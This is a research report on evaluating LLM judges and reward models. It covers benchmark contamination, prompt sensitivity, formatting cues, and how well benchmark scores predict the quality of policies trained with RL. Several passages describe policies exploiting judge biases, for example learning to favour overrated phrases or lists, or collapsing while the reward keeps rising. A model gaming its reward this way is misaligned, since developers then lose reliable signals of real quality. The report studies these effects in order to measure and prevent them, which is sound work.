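Judges can also use fluency and length as cues to the right answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters on LLMBar. In the adversarial parts of LLMBar, the wrong answer is more polished or more detailed than the right one. The four judges picked the right answer 17–47% of the time, which is below chance, while GPT-4 did so 64–77% of the time. On ordinary LLMBar pairs, the same four judges scored 53–70%. These models are old and weak by current standards, but the result shows how a judge can look competent until the more polished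 or detailed answer is the wrong one.

Some cues come from the training data. According to *RM-R1* (2025), in about 30% of the pairs in a widely used preference dataset from the company Skywork, the rejected answer contains a stray formatting marker and the preferred one doesn't. Most of these pairs concern maths and code. A judge can get all of these pairs right by looking for the marker. It would also do very well on test pairs held back from the same source, but looking for the marker would not help on a benchmark without it.

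### Overlap between training data and benchmark

The same Skywork dataset is the best-documented case of overlap with a reward benchmark. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark, shared a run of at least seven words with the training data. Of these, 530 were about maths or code.

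The overlap was apparently unintentional. The overlapping prompts came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and has it generate the user's request. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model used here, on some of the same prompts, and that the model then reproduced them.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) deleted the overlapping pairs from the Magpie subset and retrained their two reward models. The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. They suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that differed from the benchmark's.

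Both changes are close to one standard error, so the safest conclusion is that this overlap had no measurable effect. One likely reason is that although the prompts overlapped, Magpie's answers were new, and another reward model had ranked them. Seeing a prompt in training doesn't reveal which of two unfamiliar answers the benchmark's makers preferred.

A later Skywork model shows a stronger sign of overfitting. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) tested five of the company's reward models on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another reward benchmark. Each question ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should make little difference to a judge that assesses the answer itself.

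Four of the models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The company's flagship, trained on 40 million preference pairs, lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. A related model trained on 14 million fewer pairs fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, so the flagship lost its lead. The other models may have lost about 5 points just because the repeated letters make an answer easier to identify. The flagship's additional 8-point loss looks like adaptation to this benchmark, though Wang calls this possible but unproven because the company has not released the training data.

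Broader comparisons also suggest that developers have tuned models to the original RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. One trained on Prometheus 2 data and one trained on UltraFeedback score almost the same on RewardBench (86.0 and 85.0) but differ by nearly 14 points on RewardBench 2 (51.0 and 64.7). Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign of tuning to the first version.

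For a side-effect evaluator, how much overlap affects the gain depends on when it arose. If the original model had already seen the benchmark, that could raise its scores both before and after training, and much of the effect would cancel out of the gain. Overlap in the added training data would not cancel, because it could raise only the later score. SPARK's judging exercises came from maths problems, which limits the risk outside maths. The risk is greater for URPO, which trained on public preference datasets, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that other popular collections also overlap with RewardBench.

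### One prompt, one set of labels

A judge may also learn to evaluate well only in the format it was trained on. The four judges that Huang and colleagues tested all did well on their developers' own test sets, sometimes matching or beating GPT-4, but did much worse when the evaluation used a different format.

Prometheus learned to rate one answer at a time. On its own test set, its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers from another judge's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time. When it rated each answer separately and the ratings were compared, accuracy rose to 54.2%. Changing the procedure added about 30 points without further training.

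The judges also tended to ignore changes to their instructions. Auto-J, another of the four, had 58.3% accuracy on a test of invented facts when asked specifically about factual errors, and 59.6% with its standard prompt. When the researchers asked two of the judges to reason before giving a verdict, both still gave the verdict first, following the output format from their training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these four language models into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that outputs only a label, on the same data. It came within about a point of one judge on that judge's own test and beat another by three points. But it did far worse than Auto-J, so their conclusion does not fit all four judges equally well.

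The judges in that study learned by imitating existing judgements. SPARK's models learned by reinforcement, in three formats, while still practising answers, which may have kept them more flexible. But larger models without narrow judge training are sensitive to prompts too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, five versions of each judging prompt with the same intended meaning. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

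| Judges | What varied | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Nothing (same prompt, almost no randomness) | 0.89 |
| Language models | Wording of the prompt | 0.40 |
| Language models | Nothing (same prompt, ordinary randomness) | 0.39 |
| Ten human annotators | Wording of the instructions | 0.80 |

The 0.40 is the average in the breakdown by task and model, and the paper gives an even lower figure of 0.24 elsewhere. Agreement was highest (0.69) when the judge checked an answer against supplied evidence, and lowest (0.26–0.28) when it assessed general quality. Rewording the prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated.

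These results probably make judges look somewhat less stable than they are. On a five-point scale, moving from 4 to 5 counts as a full disagreement, even if the judge still ranks the answers correctly. Human reviewers also rated the equivalence of the prompts at only 76 out of 100, so some prompts had slightly different meanings. Ordinary randomness reduced agreement as much as rewording did, so a careful test has to measure both.

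To separate the effect of rewording from the judge's own inconsistency, *JudgeSense* (2026) presents 880 items under two equivalent templates and compares the disagreement between templates with the judge's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt. *JudgeSense* discarded a pilot in which one wrong setting had made the judges so erratic that the effect of rewording could not be detected. A smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated every comparison 20 times and found that a new template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

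Training on the benchmark's own prompt can therefore raise a score just by improving the match between model and prompt, much as changing the prompt did in the self-rewarding experiments.

### When a formatting gain is a real gain

A more favourable explanation for the sensitivity to format is that a model may judge well internally but lose some of that judgement when putting it into the required words. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The study traced which components affected a model's verdict when it rated something from 1 to 5 and when it classified the same thing, for instance with yes or no. The two formats shared components in the middle and later layers, and each also used its own near the output.

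They then copied the activity of the shared components from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "no". If the shared components carry the judgement, this should change the answer to "yes". Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on every RewardBench pair they tested, the larger Qwen model on 41%, and the other three models on 5–22%.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stage, which they think becomes more selective in larger models. They consider it possible but less likely that the shared activity depends on the format in those models. The evidence is therefore strongest for Qwen2.5-7B, which is closely related to the models that SPARK and URPO started from. If its judgement was already better than its verdicts, training could have raised its benchmark score by improving how it expressed that judgement.

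Such a gain would still be useful, because training with a judge requires readable scores. Suppose a policy writes eight answers per prompt, as in many GRPO runs, and the judge fails to give a readable score for 5–10% of them. Between 34% and 57% of the groups would contain at least one answer without a score, compared with 8% at a failure rate of 1%. If the training program treats a missing score as the lowest one, it will strongly discourage an answer that may have been the best of the eight.

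Adapting to one format can also help with others. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to be robust to paraphrases. Its robustness training included no typos, inserted quotation marks or swapped answer formats, but it lost less accuracy than the ordinary model on these other rewrites as a group. SPARK's gains outside maths, in a format it had not been trained on, also suggest that adaptation can carry over, although a preference for cautious descriptions might explain some of them.

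### Checks that separate the two readings

A few inexpensive checks can show which kind of gain a training method has produced. Each has to be run on the model before and after training:

| Check | Result that suggests better judgement | Result that suggests adaptation to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable and tied verdicts | Accuracy rises on pairs where both models gave a clear verdict | The gain disappears on those pairs |
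| Swap the order of the answers | Accuracy rises on pairs where both models' verdicts survive the swap | The model flips less often but is no more accurate on those pairs |
| Change the prompt template and the verdict format | The gain is similar under several templates | The gain appears only under the template used in training |
| Exchange the formatting of good and bad answers | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or reverses |
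| Hold out whole domains from training | The gain extends to them | The gain stays within the practised domains |

Averaging over several templates gives a steadier score, and it need not cost much. Subasic and colleagues obtained 86% of the stability of a five-prompt average for about twice the cost of a single prompt. But an average can hide a gain that comes from one template, so researchers should publish the separate scores too. They should also not impose a strict output format such as JSON on only one of the models, since earlier research cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that strict formats can raise or lower performance, depending on the task.

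To estimate the effect of formatting, researchers could train a control copy of the model on the same judging exercises with the correct verdicts randomly shuffled. The copy would get the same practice at reading judging prompts and producing verdicts, but it would learn nothing about which answers are better. Its benchmark gain would be a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from format alone.

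## Do higher benchmark scores lead to better policies after reinforcement learning?

A judge can pass all these checks and still be a poor source of reward. The direct test is to train several policies, each with a different judge, and see whether judges with higher benchmark scores produce better policies. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's coefficient uses only their order.

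Early results were discouraging. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies.

### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how much a policy loses by training with an imperfect judge. They call this loss policy regret. Let J(π) be the average true quality of policy π's answers, and consider all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. Then

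regret = (best J − J(π)) / (best J − worst J)

The best attainable policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. Nobody can find these two policies in practice, so the researchers estimated regret from a simpler ratio:

(J(π) − J(start)) / (J(π*) − J(start))

π* is a policy trained on the true reward with the same settings. Suppose the starting model's answers have an average quality of 2.0, training on the true reward raises it to 5.0, and training with the judge raises it only to 4.1. A higher ratio means less regret, and here the ratio is 2.1/3.0 = 0.7, so training with the judge produced 70% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

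The true reward behind human preferences is unknown, so the researchers simulated it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and used the other nine as judges, which gave 90 combinations. They used prompts from the original RewardBench to test both the judges' accuracy and the policies.

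The Pearson correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.64 with PPO, and the Spearman correlations were 0.75 and 0.61. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but an r of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in outcomes unexplained. Policies trained with similarly accurate judges often had quite different regret.

Real judges may be harder to predict than these. Flipped labels produce mostly random errors, but real judges also have consistent biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, which a policy can learn to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also warns that results from such simulations may not carry over to real settings, partly because reward models resemble one another. All ten models here came from the same starting point.

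The simulation also showed that the most useful test pairs differ between best-of-N and PPO. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-N results when the pairs contrasted a middling answer with a poor one, and of PPO results when they contrasted a very good answer with a middling one. PPO moves the policy further towards answers that score well, so the judge has to rank good answers correctly. Increasing the number of answers per prompt also made accuracy more predictive, even with the same annotation budget.

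One result is directly relevant to models trained mainly on maths. A judge's accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the maths results of best-of-N, but only 0.15 with those of PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO. The formatting cue that Wu and colleagues found in these maths pairs may also have made the accuracy figures less informative.

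### Human votes on trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead of a simulated ground truth. The researchers took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-ranked one and trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The policies and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes in total.

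The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points each. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine judges produced no measurable improvement. Those four included the two Skywork reward models, despite their very high RewardBench scores. Across the nine judges, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores.

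Frick and colleagues then looked for better predictors using Preference Proxy Evaluations, their new collection of human votes and of answers whose correctness can be checked. Accuracy at predicting individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures based on the judge's pick from up to 32 answers did worse, and measures of how well a judge ranked whole models, rather than single answers, had almost no relation to the outcome.

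The researchers divided the prompts into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts, and found that a judge's scores in its weaker categories predicted the quality of the trained policy better than its average score did. Using the weaker categories raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80, and the correlations for almost every other measure rose too. They think this is because a policy can exploit a judge's weakness in any one area during training.

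That explanation is plausible, but nine judges are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked the best predictor from many candidates after seeing the results. The votes used to test the judges came from the same website as the votes used to test the policies, so both may reflect the tastes of its users. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly.

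The choice of DPO also matters because each judge ranked a fixed set of answers once, so the policy could not search for new answers that the judge would overrate. In that respect, the experiment is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may require different qualities in a reward model.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a judge performs in both of its uses. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, code, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then chose among the answers. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. Scores in the factuality domain were the best single predictor, and scores in the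 maths domain predicted results in maths and code especially well.

They deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice of judge made less difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where a good judge can help a lot.

For the reinforcement learning experiment, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models in turn. They measured the resulting policies on nine tests, on which the starting model averaged 54.1. The judges fall into four groups:

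| Judges | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good judges, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three poor judges, matched to the policy | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 |
| Three judges built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two Tulu judges trained on other prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 | 49.2, 50.0 |

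"Matched" judges started from a Tulu model and were trained on preference data that covered the same kinds of prompts as the PPO training. Among these judges, the benchmark identified the very bad ones, some of which the researchers had trained on reversed preferences. The worst judge lowered the policy's average score by 16 points.

Above about 50, a judge's benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy it trained. The judge that scored 49.8 trained a policy to 60.2, while the judge that scored 68.7 trained one to 59.8. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a judge that scored 55.6. So the benchmark can help a developer reject bad judges, but in this experiment it could not help them choose between decent ones.

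The way the researchers selected policies may have hidden some differences. For each judge, they tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak. Developers usually need a judge because they have no independent test, and without such a test they would not know when to stop training.

### Judges from another lineage

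The three judges built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet reinforcement learning with them produced some of the worst policies. The top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while the matched judge that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

Even these judges are fairly closely related to the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a tokenizer, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not try judges from other families, such as Qwen, because PPO is complicated to run when the judge and the policy use different tokenizers.

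One of the three judges can be compared fairly cleanly with six of the Tulu judges, because all seven learned from exactly the same preference data. It scored 69.4 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 56.4. The six Tulu judges scored lower on the benchmark, between 49.8 and 60.0, but their policies scored higher, between 59.5 and 60.7. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty on drift from the starting model, and they found the same mismatch between judge scores and policy scores on RewardBench and two other benchmarks.

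A mismatch in prompts also made the policies somewhat worse. The last two judges in the table started from the policy's own model but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, which covers different prompts. Their policies finished one to four points below those of the good matched judges, even though the judges had comparable benchmark scores.

Nobody has established why lineage matters so much. In a separate test with answers from eight models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the style of the model they were built from. A Llama-based judge might therefore push a Tulu policy towards sounding like Llama instead of answering better. In best-of-16, all the candidates come from Tulu, so this preference would have less effect. This explanation fits the results but is speculative, and the evidence for the lineage effect itself comes from three judges and one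 policy. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

### Two studies from 2026

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pairs of good answers in which only one answer meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models, three from Skywork and three from the InternLM2 family, both to choose among 16 answers and to train a policy with PPO. The policy was a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A 32-billion-parameter model graded its answers against each user's requirements.

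The benchmark's Spearman correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will affect a policy.

Six judges are too few to support that conclusion. With six, a Spearman coefficient has to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each judge's accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per subject. That makes each score precise, but there are still only six scores to correlate.

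One judge causes most of the mismatch between benchmark scores and PPO results. The smallest InternLM2 model has the lowest benchmark score of the six but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. With only six judges, the experiment can't show whether the benchmark predicts policy quality very well or hardly at all.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a much larger experiment. They chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They ran each pairing three times, for a total of 156 runs. They trained the policies with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. They used another reward model, ArmoRM,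 as a proxy for the true reward.

They also tried to improve the accuracy measure with a "harm-aware" version. Ordinary accuracy penalises a judge whenever it ranks a bad answer above a good one. The harm-aware version ignores the mistake if all the bad answers score below the policy's current average reward, since training generally makes such answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted the results better, but no version of accuracy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with the policies' improvement, and some correlations were negative. They report similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model compared the policies' answers.

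The second check matters because ArmoRM is a questionable stand-in for the truth. It was one of the nine judges that Frick and colleagues tested with human voters, and the policy trained with it came fifth, only 11 points above the untrained model. But the overall result matches *R-Align* (2026), where the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained.

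### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Three of these studies used the same judges for both best-of-N and PPO, so their coefficients can be compared directly. The figures for RewardBench 2 follow from the published scores of the 17 judges:

| Sample | Judges | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues, all judges | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
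| The same, without the worst judge | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| The same, good matched judges only | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues (Spearman) | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The last row is the only exception, and the difference there is too small to matter with six judges.

Best-of-N resembles the benchmark. The judge picks the best of four existing answers in a RewardBench 2 item and the best of sixteen in best-of-16. Both depend only on the order of the scores. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so two judges that rank every answer identically can still train different policies.

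Best-of-N also limits the damage from any single error, because it can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. With best-of-16, an overrated phrase found in one answer in a thousand would appear in about 1.6% of the chosen answers, whereas reinforcement learning could spread it to most of them.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the untrained policy scored an average of 0.14. Best-of-16 raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the judge. PPO with no penalty on drift gave a wider range, from 0.08 to 0.33, and with two of the judges the policy scored lower than it had before training.

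A best-of-N trial on the developer's own policy is a compromise between a benchmark and a full training run, but it does not always predict how well a judge will train that policy. It would have worked for Ma and colleagues, whose six judges ranked nearly the same in best-of-N trials as in reinforcement learning, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. It would have failed badly for Malik and colleagues, whose three Llama-based judges were the best at choosing among Tulu's answers but among the worst at training it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PRMB* that their benchmark for counselling dialogues has a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. They trained no policies, so these figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

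### Range restriction

Low correlations among good judges are partly a matter of arithmetic. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but much less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation in the full population is r, and the spread of scores in the sample is a fraction u of the full spread, the expected correlation in the sample is

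r_sample = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

Suppose that benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.80 with policy quality across all judges, and that a study includes only top judges, whose scores have 0.3 times the full spread. Then

r_sample = 0.24 / √(1 − 0.64 + 0.0576) = 0.24 / 0.646 = 0.37

A study of leading judges could thus find a correlation of 0.37 even though the benchmark is very informative overall. With only nine judges, the measured correlation would then be negative by chance about one time in six. Frick and colleagues picked their judges from among the high scorers, so the negative correlation for RewardBench in the Chatbot Arena experiment is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it looks.

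Range restriction does not explain everything, however. The formula assumes a linear relationship, in which restricting the range weakens the correlation but doesn't change the slope. Across all twelve matched judges, each extra point on RewardBench 2 goes with about 0.3 extra points for the policy. At that slope, the policy trained with the judge that scored 68.7 should have been nearly six points better than the one trained with the judge that scored 49.8. It was 0.4 points worse, and the policies from all nine good judges finished within 1.2 points of one another. Leaving out the worst judge reduces the slope to 0.13, which still predicts a difference of about 2.5 points.

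The relationship does flatten in this experiment, but the cause may be the policy rather than the judges. All nine policies scored close to 60.3, which the Tulu model reaches when trained with DPO on the same preference data. That may be about as far as this model can get with this kind of training. A better judge might still help with a stronger policy or a harder task.

Range restriction is a less likely explanation for the weak correlations in Shang and colleagues' experiment, because they chose their 13 judges to cover a wide range of scores.

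### Applying the correlations to side-effect evaluators

Leaving aside *R-Align*, the five studies that trained policies with several judges used 55 judges in total, counting a few twice. Researchers had trained all of them as reward models, so none is a side-effect evaluator. The correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality for side-effect evaluators is unknown.

A few experiments, including URPO and Lin and colleagues' test of implicit rewards, have trained a policy with a side-effect evaluator, but each used too few evaluators to measure a correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality. In Lin and colleagues' test, the more accurate of the two produced the better policy, but the evaluators also differed in other ways.

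If the PPO results for RewardBench 2 did apply, the starting point of a gain would matter more than its size. SPARK's text model rose from 49.5 to 58.8. The matched judges with the closest scores, 49.8 and 59.1, trained policies that scored 60.2 and 60.3, so the nine-point gain would have made almost no difference to the policy. SPARK's smaller vision model rose only from 45.8 to 49.3, but in this range higher-scoring judges still trained better policies, and interpolating linearly between the neighbouring judges would give a policy improvement of about 1.7 points. URPO's 1.6-point lead over a dedicated judge on the original RewardBench also falls within the range where the nine good judges trained equally good policies.

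These comparisons are only illustrative. The judges in the PPO experiment output a number with many decimal places, while SPARK and URPO write their verdicts as text. Tied ratings could therefore make SPARK and URPO less useful in training than their benchmark accuracy suggests.

The findings about lineage are more encouraging. A side-effect evaluator comes from the same model as its policy, so their lineages should not be mismatched, though they could be if a developer used SPARK's Qwen-based judge to train a Llama model. But mismatched prompts are a problem even when an evaluator scores its own policy, because a judge like SPARK's, which was trained as a judge only on maths, would be needed mainly for other subjects.

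These correlations all compare different judges, but a reported gain is the change in one judge's score after training. To test whether such a gain leads to a better policy, one could train two copies of the same policy, one with the original judge and one with the improved judge, and compare them on an independent test. This would need repeated runs, because the policies trained with the nine good judges differed so little that a single run could easily rank the wrong one higher.

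## Why do judges with equal scores train different policies?

*R-Align* found that judges' accuracy barely tracked the quality of the policies they trained. It begins with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differs by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO and identical settings. For each prompt, the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer already written by another model, and −1 if not. An answer much longer than the reference also earned −1.

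The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on independent tests of conversation, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The researchers looked for an explanation in the reasons the two judges wrote. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One answer is sympathetic and gives advice as a list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge picks the first answer because a list is easier to scan. The verdict is right, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists rather than to be sympathetic.

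*R-Align* calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

RRM-32B judges 88.5% of RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, but its reasons are wrong for 36.7% of those verdicts, so its fidelity is 0.885 × 0.633 = 56.0%.

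| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B | Fidelity: RRM-32B | Fidelity: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 44.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 | 24.5 | 41.1 |

The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than those elsewhere in this report because the researchers left out the Ties domain and split each item into three pairs, so that guessing yields 50%.

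These measurements depend heavily on one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and then decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3, it summarised human annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, it had only the label and was told to justify it, if necessary by pointing to minor matters such as tone or formatting. When Gemini judged the Preference Proxy Evaluations pairs itself, it disagreed with 37% of the labels, so for that share of the pairs it had written reasons for a choice it would not have made.

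Gemini also has the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three benchmarks (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%), as one would expect when a model grades its reasons against others it wrote itself. Human annotators checked its grading on only 53 verdicts, all by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, and largely agreed with it (an F1 of 0.90). A judge fails even if its reasons are merely vague, so one that thinks carefully but reports briefly could look worse than it is.

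### How well fidelity predicts the policy

The researchers compared RRM-32B with six Qwen3 judges, three with 8 billion parameters and three with 14 billion. Fidelity correlated with the average score of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, which combines ordinary accuracy with very low fidelity and a failed policy. The published scores of the other six judges are enough to recalculate the correlations without it:

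| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven judges | Fidelity, all seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every benchmark, but accuracy now looks somewhat useful. Both sets of figures are imprecise because they come from six or seven judges. The judges' accuracy also covers a narrow range (72.9 to 76.3 on HelpSteer3), which lowers its correlation.

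Two of the six judges were also trained to give reasons that match Gemini's. These two have the highest fidelity for their size and trained the best policies, which is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence that fidelity would predict the results of judges trained in other ways.

### A benchmark gain that did not reach the policy

*R-Align* also compares the same judge before and after training, which is the comparison that matters most for a reported gain. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a judge in two ways. One version earned reward for the right verdict alone, while the other earned it only if its reasons also matched the reference. They then used each trained version, and the original Qwen3-8B, as the judge for training a Qwen3-8B policy. Because judge and policy started from the same model, a difference in lineage cannot explain the results.

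| Judge | RewardBench 2 pairs | Fidelity on the same pairs | Policy: average of eight tests | Policy: three conversation tests | Policy: five tests with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | 53.9 | 47.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 53.7 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 55.4 |

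Training on verdicts raised the judge's RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points, removing more than a third of its errors, but the policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. A developer who saw only the judge's gain would have wrongly expected a better policy.

The half-point drop is too small to count as harm, since it comes from one policy per judge and two of the tests, both from AIME, have only 30 problems each. It combines two larger changes: the policy trained with the improved judge did 4.5 points better on the conversation tests and 3.5 points worse on maths, science, code and precise instructions. All the training prompts came from conversations with chatbots, so the judge may have become better at scoring the kind of responses the policy was trained on, while its scores did less to preserve the policy's other skills.

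Testing on a second benchmark would have raised doubts about the gain. The same training left the judge's HelpSteer3 accuracy unchanged at 72.9, although the training data included HelpSteer3 examples. It raised the judge's score on Preference Proxy Evaluations by 1.5 points.

Fidelity does not explain this case either, since it rose by 3.7 points on RewardBench 2 while the policy did not improve. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, training on verdicts lowered fidelity by 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, yet the policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. These changes in the policies are tiny, but they suggest that fidelity distinguishes very good judges from very bad ones more reliably than it distinguishes similar judges.

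### Comparing judges with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a Qwen team, measures how well judges' reasons match those of human annotators. The team took the annotators' written comments from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split them into separate points. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another model counted how many of the human points those reasons matched. A broad reason could match only one point. The resulting score, called rationale consistency, was almost the same whether a plain chat model or a much stronger reasoning model did the matching.

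OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate on these pairs, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, the user wants advertisements for a product called Tips in under 100 characters. Both models choose the better answer. o3 checks the lengths and finds that the losing answer never names the product. o3-mini cites the emoji and a heading that reads "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and its rationale includes none of the four points that the annotators made.

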